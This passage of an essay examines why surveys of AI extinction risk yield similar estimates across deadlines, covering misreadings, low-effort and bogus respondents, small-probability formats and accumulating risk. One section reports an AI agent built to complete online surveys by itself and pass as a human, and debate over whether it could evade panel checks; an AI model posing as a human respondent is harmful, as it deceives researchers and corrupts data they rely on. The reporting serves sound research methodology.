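People also misread probabilities on less alarming subjects. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days with weather conditions like today's. Two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this interpretation, but only a third to a fifth of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would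 rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. Several people in New York and Berlin, explaining the forecast in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain. They had mistaken a probability for a share of experts, the reverse of the mistake in the LEAP report.

These people understood the number 30 but were unsure what it was 30% of. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast, because the probability of a single event doesn't specify which class of events it refers to. For rain, the class is at least easy to state. An AI catastrophe can happen only once, and there is no record of centuries like this one, so respondents have to invent the class. They may think of possible futures, or of experts who expect the worst, and the share of worried experts doesn't grow if the question covers ninety more years.

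Familiarity with rain probabilities helped people understand them surprisingly little. New York's forecasts had included them since 1965 and Amsterdam's since 1975, but how long a country had used them did not predict how well its people understood them. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.2. The misreadings also made little practical difference. The average probability at which people would take an umbrella was 56% among those who understood the forecast as meteorologists do and 51% to 54% among the others. In an AI survey, however, respondents produce the number themselves instead of interpreting someone else's, as the pedestrians did, so a misunderstanding directly affects the result.

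Economists have had a very similar argument about contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a public good such as cleaner water. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people would pay barely more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up only those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. He concluded that the sums expressed ideological values. Later, with Jack Knetsch, he argued that respondents were paying for moral satisfaction. Both times he inferred an attitude from flat answers, as in the affect reading of the AI estimates.

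Carson (1997) replies in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the fault usually lies in the survey. Kahneman had used a short telephone interview that barely described the lakes. People who get a poor description may value a larger or smaller good than the one offered, or treat it as a symbol of a bigger cause. They may also measure it in different terms from the researcher, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. Each of these problems can flatten answers, and Carson's remedy for them all is a clearer description and a more believable plan.

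Carson also gives an example in which the flat answer is reasonable. Researchers tell one group that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species, and another group that it will protect two. The second group may realise that all five live there and would be protected, and so offer the same amount. Similarly, respondents who think that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone may reasonably give both outcomes the same probability.

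Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for the lakes in all of Ontario than for those in Muskoka. The answers in this famous example were therefore less flat than their reputation, and Kahneman had not published a statistical test. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, argue that design problems can create spurious evidence of insensitivity, and they give an example in which people did respond to the size of the good. Carson was defending a method he used himself, but the other side had interests too, since Exxon had sponsored a collection of the critics' research. His argument makes misunderstanding a serious alternative to the moral explanation, though it doesn't show that misunderstanding causes every flat result.

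### Answer options as hints

Respondents infer what a question means partly from the answer options. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues found that people assume the researcher built the list of options around typical answers, so they take the middle to be average and the ends to be extreme. For example, people report watching more television when the options cover longer viewing times.

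Two people who had each run a survey about existential risk from AI argued online about how to ask the question. One had simply asked for a probability, while the other had offered 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. The first objected that such a list makes low probabilities look like the normal answer. That objection is fair, but removing the small options would create the opposite problem, since a respondent who believes 0.01% needs an option that low. The middle option on the list is 20%, while the middle of an ordinary scale from 0 to 100 is 50%. On either scale, an unsure respondent who looks to the middle for guidance sees the same number whether the question is about ten years or a hundred.

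The critic of the vote-share question had a similar objection to LEAP's three scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was a lot of progress for the lowest option and might raise expectations. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. As the critic said, measuring how much a question's options influence people requires at least two versions of the question.

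Answer ranges can also hide differences that respondents perceive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Kestin and Soares adapted the general extinction question from AI Impacts and replaced the free answer with seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". The LEAP experts' medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 would both fall in that range, so the answers would not show the almost sevenfold rise.

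The Harvard survey did not vary the harm or the period, so it can't test for flatness directly, but it shows how coarse such a scale is. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 61% chose the same range twice. That group would include anyone whose estimate moved from 41% to 59%, while a move from 59% to 61% would appear as a 20-point rise because Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint.

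The median before the talk was in the 40–60% range, far above the median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The two groups were asked different questions, although most of the wording was the same. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have raised the estimates of anyone who expects governments to step in. They also point out that the audience had chosen to attend, that more than two years had passed, and that the response format was different.

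### Making the words noticeable

If people give similar estimates for different deadlines because they misread the question, a clearer question should make the estimates differ more. Researchers could print the deadline in bold or put it at the start of the sentence for a random half of respondents, then ask everyone what the deadline was. Estimates for ten and a hundred years should differ more among people who can recall the deadline than among those who can't.

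Each person in such a test should see only one deadline, so that the bold type can't prompt them to change their second answer. The two periods should also be far apart. If half of the respondents in the AI Impacts survey misread the question, preventing that would have widened the gap between the hundred-year and general means only from 1.8 points to 3.6, which might be hard to distinguish from chance even with groups of that size. With the invented figures of 2% for ten years and 18% for a hundred, the same correction would raise the ratio between the averages from 1.7 to 9.

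Such a result would not show how the misreaders arrived at their number. Someone who missed the deadline and answered "Will AI end in disaster?" could have based an answer of 20% on an argument or on a bad feeling. But if people who can repeat the deadline still give the same answer for ten years as for a hundred, misreading the deadline can't be the reason.

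## Low effort and careless answers

A person can read and understand the deadline but not bother to work out what difference it makes. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people have limited mental resources and try to use as few of them as they can. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied this idea to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (1991). He argued that people are more likely to satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer, when a question is harder, and less likely to when they are more able or more motivated.

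Satisficing can be weak or strong. A weak satisficer searches their memory and forms a judgment, but does neither thoroughly. For example, they might picture a single disaster, find it far-fetched and write 5%. A strong satisficer skips both steps and writes 5% because a small number seems like a sensible answer to a question about extinction.

Low effort is sometimes compatible with the affect reading. A weak satisficer may consult a feeling because doing so is quick, and their number would then reflect worry. A strong satisficer hasn't consulted any thought or feeling about AI, so their number can't reflect worry about it.

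All three of Krosnick's conditions make satisficing likely when the question is about AI and extinction. The question is hard because there are no similar past centuries to base an estimate on. AI researchers know the technology and are good with numbers, but as far as Grace and colleagues know, they have no unusual skill at forecasting. They also have little reason to try hard, since someone who gives 5% for the next hundred years will never learn whether 3% or 15% would have been better. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can see how accurate they have been.

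### Copying an earlier answer

A respondent who has just answered 10% for ten years can finish the hundred-year version fastest by writing 10% again. This straightlining produces identical answers regardless of how the respondent feels about the risk, but it can only happen when the same person sees both versions. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey each saw only one, so straightlining can't explain why the general and hundred-year groups had the same median.

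Copying an answer from an earlier question could have had a similar effect. Researchers had already answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and anyone who had put 5% there could write 5% again for whichever version of the extinction question they got. This would make the groups' answers more alike, because the earlier question was the same for everyone. Some people may have done this, but it can't have been the norm, because the earlier answers averaged 9%, while the averages for the three extinction questions ran from 14.4% to 19.4%.

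LEAP's steeply rising medians are also evidence against straightlining as a general explanation, because copying an earlier answer is easiest when the same person gives figures for several dates.

When each person answers both versions, comparing the first answers with all the answers shows how much copying matters. Suppose a careful person would say 1% for ten years and 10% for a hundred, and 40% of respondents copy their first answer to the second question. If a random half of the sample starts with each version, the averages are 2.8% and 8.2%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to about threefold. The first answers alone still average 1% and 10%, because none of them were copied. If the first answers in a real survey are flat too, something other than copying is responsible.

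### How a careless minority flattens an average

People who take no notice of the content of a question can flatten either kind of comparison, because they give the same sort of number whichever version they get. Suppose that a share *s* of the sample answers this way and that their answers average *g*. The rest read the question, and their answers average *m*. Then

observed mean = (1 − s) × m + s × g

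Only *m* depends on the question. If careful people average *m₁* for the short period and *m₂* for the long one, then *g* cancels out when we subtract:

difference between observed means = (1 − s) × (m₂ − m₁)

If 30% of people are careless, the difference between the averages shrinks by 30%, whatever they write. The ratio can shrink far more, because the same quantity, *s* × *g*, is added to both averages. Suppose the careless 30% average 50%, a natural answer for someone with no idea, and careful people give 1% for the short period and 10% for the long one. The means become 15.7% and 22%, so the ratio falls from 10 to 1.4. When the true estimates are smaller, fewer careless people are enough to hide the ratio between them.

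| Share of careless answers (averaging 50%) | Means if careful people give 1% and 10% | Means if careful people give 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% and 12% (3.5 times) | 2.6% and 3.5% (1.3 times) |
| 10% | 5.9% and 14% (2.4 times) | 5.1% and 5.9% (1.2 times) |
| 30% | 15.7% and 22% (1.4 times) | 15.1% and 15.7% (1.04 times) |

The medians, by contrast, stay at exactly 1% and 10% in the example with 30% careless answers. The other 70% all wrote the same number, so that number is the middle answer whatever the careless 30% wrote.

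Real answers are more spread out, so careless ones will usually shift the median a little. But they can only hold it at the same number for both versions if many of them are that number. Suppose 30% of people write 5% without thinking. The overall median will be 5% as long as between 29% and 71% of the careful people answer below 5%. Shortening the deadline could raise that share from 35% to 65%, and the median wouldn't move despite this large change of opinion. Careless people who scatter their answers, or who all write 50%, can't fix the median at 5% in this way. Even if most people were careless, the median of their answers would have to be 5%.

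In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range can't be above the median of 5%, so the top can't be above 24%, and at most a quarter of the researchers gave a higher figure. The example in which 30% answer 50% therefore doesn't fit this survey. It is harder to rule out that a group of researchers answered 5% without thinking.

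Low effort could hide a large difference between the general and hundred-year means only if most of the sample was careless. If 30% of researchers in both groups had answered carelessly, the 1.8-point gap between the means would widen to only 2.6 points among the careful ones. Low effort doesn't explain the higher loss-of-control estimates either, because answers that ignore the question tend to shrink a gap between randomly assigned groups rather than create one.

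### Catching people who don't read

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, measured carelessness by hiding an instruction in what looked like an ordinary question about leisure activities. The instruction was to ignore the question and write "I read the instructions". Among 336 Stanford students who were thinking of studying psychology, 17.5% failed. The failure rate was 28.7% among 87 students with no such plans, but 14% among 57 similar students who filled in the forms under supervision. These differences roughly fit Krosnick's account, since interest and supervision both give people a reason to try.

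The check also helps show how inattention affects answers. In one experiment, 213 people at New York University imagined lying on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch them a soda. Some were told that the only place selling drinks was a run-down grocery store, and others that it was a fancy resort. They all said how much they would pay and then took the attention check, which 46% failed.

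People who passed would pay $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. People who failed would pay $2.43 and $3.05, but that difference wasn't reliable, and in the sample as a whole the effect of the wording disappeared. However, the inattentive people's answers varied so much that a difference of a dollar could have gone undetected. A direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to the wording was inconclusive.

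A second experiment, with 144 people, is more convincing. Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made the 50 people who failed it retry until they passed. These people then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like the people who had passed the first time. So the inattentive people in the first experiment probably did have views about resort prices but had missed the words saying where the soda was sold.

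Making people read carefully could also make their estimates of AI risk less flat, because the general and hundred-year versions of the extinction question differ by only a few words, like the two versions of the soda question. But noticing the word "resort" is enough to bring a higher price to mind, while a person who notices "within the next 100 years" still has to work out what the deadline does to a small probability. The extra sensitivity in the soda question also wasn't a sign of better judgment, since the soda is the same wherever it comes from. And in later experiments on well-known effects of question wording and order, an attention check at the start didn't change the size of the effects.

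Asking people whether they tried doesn't seem to help much in identifying careless answers. In the first soda experiment, people who failed the check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9 and those who passed rated theirs at 5.6, although those who failed had finished faster, in an average of 153 seconds compared with 191. Some people also miss short instructions. When Oppenheimer and colleagues told more than 1,000 undergraduates to click on a small blue circle and leave the rating scale alone, about 7% clicked on the scale, which had no question attached.

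### Bogus respondents

Many polls of the public use opt-in panels, which people join online to earn rewards for each survey they complete. Pew Research Center explains that this gives people a reason to take as many surveys as possible, as fast as they can without being disqualified.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources of respondents, using more than 60,000 interviews. Pew reported that between 4% and 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. In another opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of people who described themselves as Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew notes that the true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to 0%.

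When the true figure is close to zero, a survey measures almost nothing but careless answers. If a panel estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, most careful respondents might put it at a small fraction of 1%. But if 5% of the answers were bogus and averaged 50%, the mean couldn't fall below 2.5%, however short the deadline. If bogus respondents' tendency to answer "yes" also leads them to pick high percentages, the minimum would be higher still. The median would barely change, which is a good reason to prefer it for public surveys of rare events.

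Bogus respondents are hard to remove afterwards. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening them out. Matching people against voter records made the estimates less accurate because it also removed genuine respondents. Oppenheimer and colleagues worry similarly about dropping everyone who fails an attention check, and recommend making them read the instructions instead.

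### Answers written by machines

Language models are a new kind of survey respondent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent that can complete one survey would still have to build a believable account on a panel and avoid the checks that panels run across surveys. They also distinguish such agents from people who ask a chatbot for help. Westwood has withheld his code, so they can't test his claims. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific,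 a company that supplies survey respondents, and another has advised it.

Prolific also paid for a study of how common the problem is. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a tool made by the company flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It seems fair to object, as Westwood does, that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't examine the tool.

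The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that took the survey for comparison did better than humans on nearly every measure. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks that most of the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. Some apparent bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes tracing suspicious answers to people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money.

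A simple script, or a person who can't read the question, will answer without regard to the deadline and so flatten the results as the mixture formula describes. A modern chatbot would probably have the opposite effect, because it reads every word and, if it sees both versions, can easily give a larger figure for a hundred years than for ten. People who pass survey questions to a chatbot may therefore make the results look less flat than their own answers would have. Using chatbots this way is already common in some settings. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts the reported use of language models in text-heavy online piecework at close to one third.

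None of this matters much for the 2023 AI Impacts results. The researchers in that survey hadn't joined a panel, and each got a private link by email because they had recently published a paper.

### Researchers who finished the survey

AI Impacts offered researchers $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey that took about 15 minutes. When it first tried the offer on a small group, paid researchers were much more likely to take part than unpaid ones. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 90% answered the question people skipped most. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page.

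This is good evidence that researchers didn't leave in protest or boredom, which is the concern AI Impacts was addressing. It is much weaker evidence of how hard they thought. The $50 didn't depend on the quality of the answers, so someone who wants the money but doesn't want to think about extinction will still fill in the box. They might even skip fewer questions than a conscientious respondent, who may leave a question blank because they don't know the answer.

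The survey contains one better test of carelessness. Researchers answered several questions with three figures each, such as the probability that AI will be able to do a task within 10, 20 and 50 years. The probability can't fall as the period gets longer, but 196 of the 2,778 respondents (7%) gave at least one set of answers in which it did. Three different numbers chosen at random will be in rising order only one time in six. Each researcher was meant to answer such questions about four tasks, so someone who answered them all at random would almost certainly give a falling probability at least once. Few researchers can therefore have been answering at random. Seven of the 196 had also given answers that added up to 100%, so they may have misunderstood the format.

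But the test only catches answers that are out of order, so it can miss strong satisficing. A researcher who wrote 10, 50 and 90% for every task without considering any of them would pass, and so would one who wrote the same number three times.

Another way to look for low effort is to compare respondents by how much they had already thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked researchers to choose from five levels, ranging from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (for people with a particular interest). The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among researchers in the two lowest levels, the same as among researchers overall, and 9% among those in the two highest.

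The 9% doesn't necessarily mean that thinking harder raises the estimate. As Grace and colleagues say, people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned. One table in their paper makes the two groups look much further apart, with 71% of the people who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. That can't be right if both groups had a median of 5% for the same outcome, as the next table reports, so the medians for extinction are the safer comparison.

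The shared 5% median is evidence against one version of the low-effort explanation, in which people with no prior views mostly gave up and wrote 50%. Their median would then have been 50%. But it fits another version equally well, in which researchers with no basis for an estimate write 5% because they want a number that is small but not dismissive. In that case, the people with the least basis for an estimate would be keeping the median at 5%.

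How much respondents have already thought about the question is also a poor measure of the effort they put into answering it. Someone who has never considered it may spend two minutes on it, while someone who settled on a figure years ago can write it down in two seconds. AI Impacts described "a lot" of thought as enough "to have my own views on the topic". People with their own views are the most likely to have a p(doom) ready, so the researchers who have thought most about the topic could give the flattest answers.

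The 5% for researchers who had thought little also combines all three versions of the extinction question, so it can't show whether they were less sensitive to the deadline than others. AI Impacts could check this with its existing data by comparing the general and hundred-year answers separately for people who had thought little and people who had thought a lot. If the survey software recorded how long each person spent on the page, comparing quick and slow respondents would test effort more directly.

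## Small probabilities and risks that accumulate

Even a respondent who reads the whole question and tries hard has to express a small chance in the survey's units and work out how much it grows over a longer period. A mistake in either step can produce a flat answer.

### Chances below one percent

A chance of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01%, and a chance of 1 in 10 million is 0.00001%. A person who thinks in whole percents would have to round each to 0%, which suggests that the event is impossible, or to 1%, which is 100 times too high for the first and 100,000 times too high for the second. Someone who believes that AI has a 0.03% chance of causing extinction within ten years and a 0.3% chance within a hundred would probably write the same number for both, even though the second is ten times the first.

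Rounding can hide much larger differences than that. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The last figure is 3,800 times the first, but all three are 0 when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasts that specialists in world politics made in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the probability of rare events, such as a country declaring itself a nuclear power, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some complained that the scale was too coarse at the bottom. The researchers told them to write 0 if the probability seemed closer to 0 than to 0.1, and 65% of the answers were zeros. A forecaster who put the probability at 1%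 within five years and 4% within twenty-five had to write 0 both times, so the answers did not show the increase. Tetlock and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have used another method.

A box that accepts decimals doesn't help people who can't convert a small chance into a percentage. The psychologist Isaac Lipkus and his colleagues published a numeracy test in 2001 that Ellen Peters and others have since used in research on decisions. In one question, the chance of winning a car in a sweepstake is 1 in 1,000, and people have to work out what percentage of tickets win. The answer is 0.1%, and even well-educated people find questions like this difficult. Conversion errors don't always flatten answers. If someone always puts the decimal point one place too far to the right, their numbers are all ten times too high, but the ratios between them are correct. The answers become flat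 if someone correctly writes 1% for 1 in 100 but also writes 1% for 1 in 1,000.

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and their colleagues tried to solve the problem by designing a scale with a magnified section for chances below 1%. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer used the idea in a 2011 study of swine flu, because a person who answers 0% may feel invulnerable or may be rounding down a small chance. The magnified section lets people who would otherwise round down give their actual estimate.

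Even practised forecasters get little training in this range, partly because of how tournaments score them. The common Brier rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, although they differ by a factor of a hundred. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If it does happen, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.9998.

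Karger and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of existential risks with a logarithmic rule. If the event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1 in 100, 9.2 for 1 in 10,000, and infinite for 0. They also suggest splitting an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps. A forecaster who gives three steps probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 1 in 2,000 without having to judge so small a number directly. They expect tiny estimates made without such help to be unstable, because people tend to give a remote danger too much weight when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise.

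None of this explains much about the AI Impacts medians. A median of 5% or 10% is well above the bottom of the scale, and in the 2024 round only about a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or lower. Rounding to whole percents can even make answers look steeper, since the LEAP experts' medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% would become 0%, 2% and 5%. Rounding flattens answers only when both probabilities are very small, which is most likely when the deadline is near, the harm is extreme, or the respondent is a sceptic.

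### Two percent or one in thirty million

The tournament's organisers also tried changing the format of the question, which had a far bigger effect than rounding could produce. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the tournament's main results. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. The graduates' median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament experts' medians of 6% and 3%.

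In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000.

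Two things had changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. One was the format. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people usually see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with events like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%. The commenter also thought that 0.1% sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, although they are the same. Someone who has no number in mind and wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might then choose 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other.

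People may have learned something useful from the other change, the list of examples, such as that even being killed by lightning has only a 1 in 300,000 chance. They may also have taken the list as a hint about which answers were normal, as people can with a list of answer options. Both medians were slightly longer odds than those of a newborn becoming president.

Separating the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format would take at least two more groups, which another commenter proposed. One group would see rare events, such as lightning deaths, expressed as percentages. The other would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the first group's estimates fell sharply and the second group's didn't, the examples would be responsible. Adding groups that see no examples would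 show whether the common events were raising the estimates.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because readers may take the larger denominator for the larger risk and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who makes that mistake would raise X to express a greater danger. They might also give a larger X for a hundred years than for ten, although the risk accumulates over time and X should therefore be smaller.

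### Would anyone write 5% and mean a millionth?

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace responds to the experiment, which raises the possibility that researchers who wrote 5% meant something far smaller. She doubts this because someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5.

Grace also asks what higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, would mean if 5% stood for less than 1%. It would be odd if all of these were garbled attempts at tiny numbers, and also odd if the people who wrote 10% or more meant it while hardly anybody who wrote 5% did. She accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them wouldn't affect the median and would hardly affect the mean.

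Her argument works well against the idea that people round a tiny estimate up to 5%. It works less well against the idea that people have no estimate until they see the answer box and then write 5% because it sounds suitably small, since they aren't rounding up a smaller number.

Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, and she calls it extreme and surprising. She argues that even if it turned out to be common among people with a quantitative education, it would still be unclear which format gives more reliable answers. She adds that if people believed the tiny numbers, those who had thought more about the subject should have given much lower estimates. In her survey they gave similar or somewhat higher ones, though they may have thought more about it because they were concerned.

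She is right that the lower number isn't automatically the better one. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as an asteroid, was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' second answer of 1 in 15 million covered every cause, including nuclear war and AI, and was still more than 600 times lower.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A commenter replied that the gap was nearly six orders of magnitude, so the effect could be much smaller for experts and still change their estimates enormously. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters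 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

### A lower number is not a flatter one

Flatness concerns the difference between two answers in the same format, so this experiment is not evidence for it. Answers that can fall by a factor of 600,000 may mean little, but if a person divides both their ten-year and their hundred-year estimates by 600,000, the ratio between them stays the same.

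The graduates' own medians illustrate this. Their figure for AI was 40% of their figure for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half when they answered in the "1 in X" format. The estimates themselves collapsed, but the ratio hardly changed, and in both formats the figure for AI was smaller than the total, as it should be.

Their percentage answers for AI weren't flat over time either. The median for extinction from AI rose from 0.001% by 2030 to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The 0.001% median also shows that people can give very small probabilities when asked for a percentage.

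For extinction through nuclear war, by contrast, the graduates' medians were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A constant risk that reaches 1% by 2030 would reach about 9% by 2100, so these answers are much too flat if the danger is steady. The same people gave them in the same survey, so a general inability to think about time can't explain them alone. Dread of nuclear war might explain them, and so might the difficulty of expressing small chances. Suppose a respondent believes in a constant risk that comes to 0.2% by 2030, 0.7% by 2050 and 1.9% by 2100. If they round to whole percents and write 1% for any possible risk below that, their answers will be 1%, 1% and 2%.

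To find out whether many individuals did this, researchers would need each person's three answers and a count of how many people used decimals.

### Adding up the years

The second task is to combine a risk over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who estimates a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and needs the chance over a century. The constant-risk formula gives 63.4%. A person who mistakenly adds the yearly chances gets 100%, and one who averages them gets 1%.

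Averaging would produce perfectly flat answers even from respondents who aren't worried, and they could do it unintentionally. Reusing an undated p(doom) for every period has the same effect.

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. A contraceptive that fails 5% of its users in a year would fail 40% of them over ten years, if the risk stayed the same. In a 1990 study of judgments about contraception, the psychologists Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff found that people underestimated how much the risk builds up. Tetlock and colleagues describe the tendency to underestimate accumulating risk as well replicated.

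They also offer an explanation for it that closely fits the AI surveys. When asked for a probability, people may find it more natural to judge how strongly a person, country or system is disposed to cause the event. They may conclude, for example, that a regime is aggressive. That judgment stays the same whether the question is about next year or the next 25 years. Respondents then have to turn "aggressive" into a percentage, and the one they choose for the first period limits how far they raise their answers for later ones.

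People can judge AI in the same way. A respondent may decide that advanced AI is "quite dangerous", translate that into 10%, and have no reason to give a different number for a different deadline. This explanation works even if each person sees only one version of the question, as in the AI Impacts survey. It is an alternative to the affect explanation, because "AI is dangerous" can be a conclusion from evidence as well as a feeling, and either would lead to the same estimate at every deadline.

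Researchers can also get the arithmetic wrong in the other direction. To turn a hundred-year estimate of 5% into a ten-year one, a researcher has to reduce it to about 0.5%. If they don't reduce it enough, the ten-year figure will be too high. If they divide correctly but prefer whole numbers, they will round to 0% or 1%. So when someone gives 5% for both periods, either figure may be their considered estimate and the other a mistake, and we can't tell which from the matching answers alone.

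### Syria over three months and six

Forecasts on ordinary political questions can also stay nearly flat as the time period grows. A clear example comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. Daniel Kahneman had expected the forecasters to pay too little attention to the period in the question, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this. Ordinary forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six (Tetlock and Gardner, *Superforecasting*, 2015). If the risk were constant, a 40% chance over three months would mean a 64% chance over six.

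The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. A constant risk would have raised the first figure to 28%, so their estimates were still slightly too flat, but far less so than the others'.

Although some of the volunteers may have cared a great deal about Syria, most had nothing to fear personally from the fall of the regime, and many people would have welcomed it. Their answers were still about as flat as they could be. The difference between the two groups also suggests that skill matters, but superforecasters probably put in more effort too, and the comparison can't separate skill from effort.

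### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

The world-politics study used longer periods. It had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they worked through about one country per minute. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged where borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers reminded the forecasters that a risk can't fall as the period gets longer, and that it was up to them how quickly it rises. Those instructions alone could have produced rising numbers.

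On average, the forecasts rose by 4 percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year horizons and by another 8 between 10 and 25 years, so the forecasters weren't just repeating a number. But the later rise was somewhat smaller than a constant risk would produce, since a risk that adds 4 points in the second five years would add about 11 in the following fifteen.

Tetlock and colleagues checked this more carefully by calculating what each five-year forecast implied for the longer periods. If someone gave 0.2 for five years, the constant-risk formula gives 0.36 for ten and 0.67 for twenty-five, while simple addition gives 0.4 and 1. The actual forecasts missed the constant-risk figures by an average of 0.08 and the addition figures by 0.10. They were therefore closer to the right method than to simple addition, though an average error of 8 percentage points is considerable for events this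 rare. Most people who gave at least 0.1 for the first five years gave too low a probability for the longer periods. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the formula.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Here we compare their mean answers with the probabilities that a constant risk would produce.

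| Period | Proliferation specialists | Constant risk from their 10-year figure | Other forecasters | Constant risk from their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

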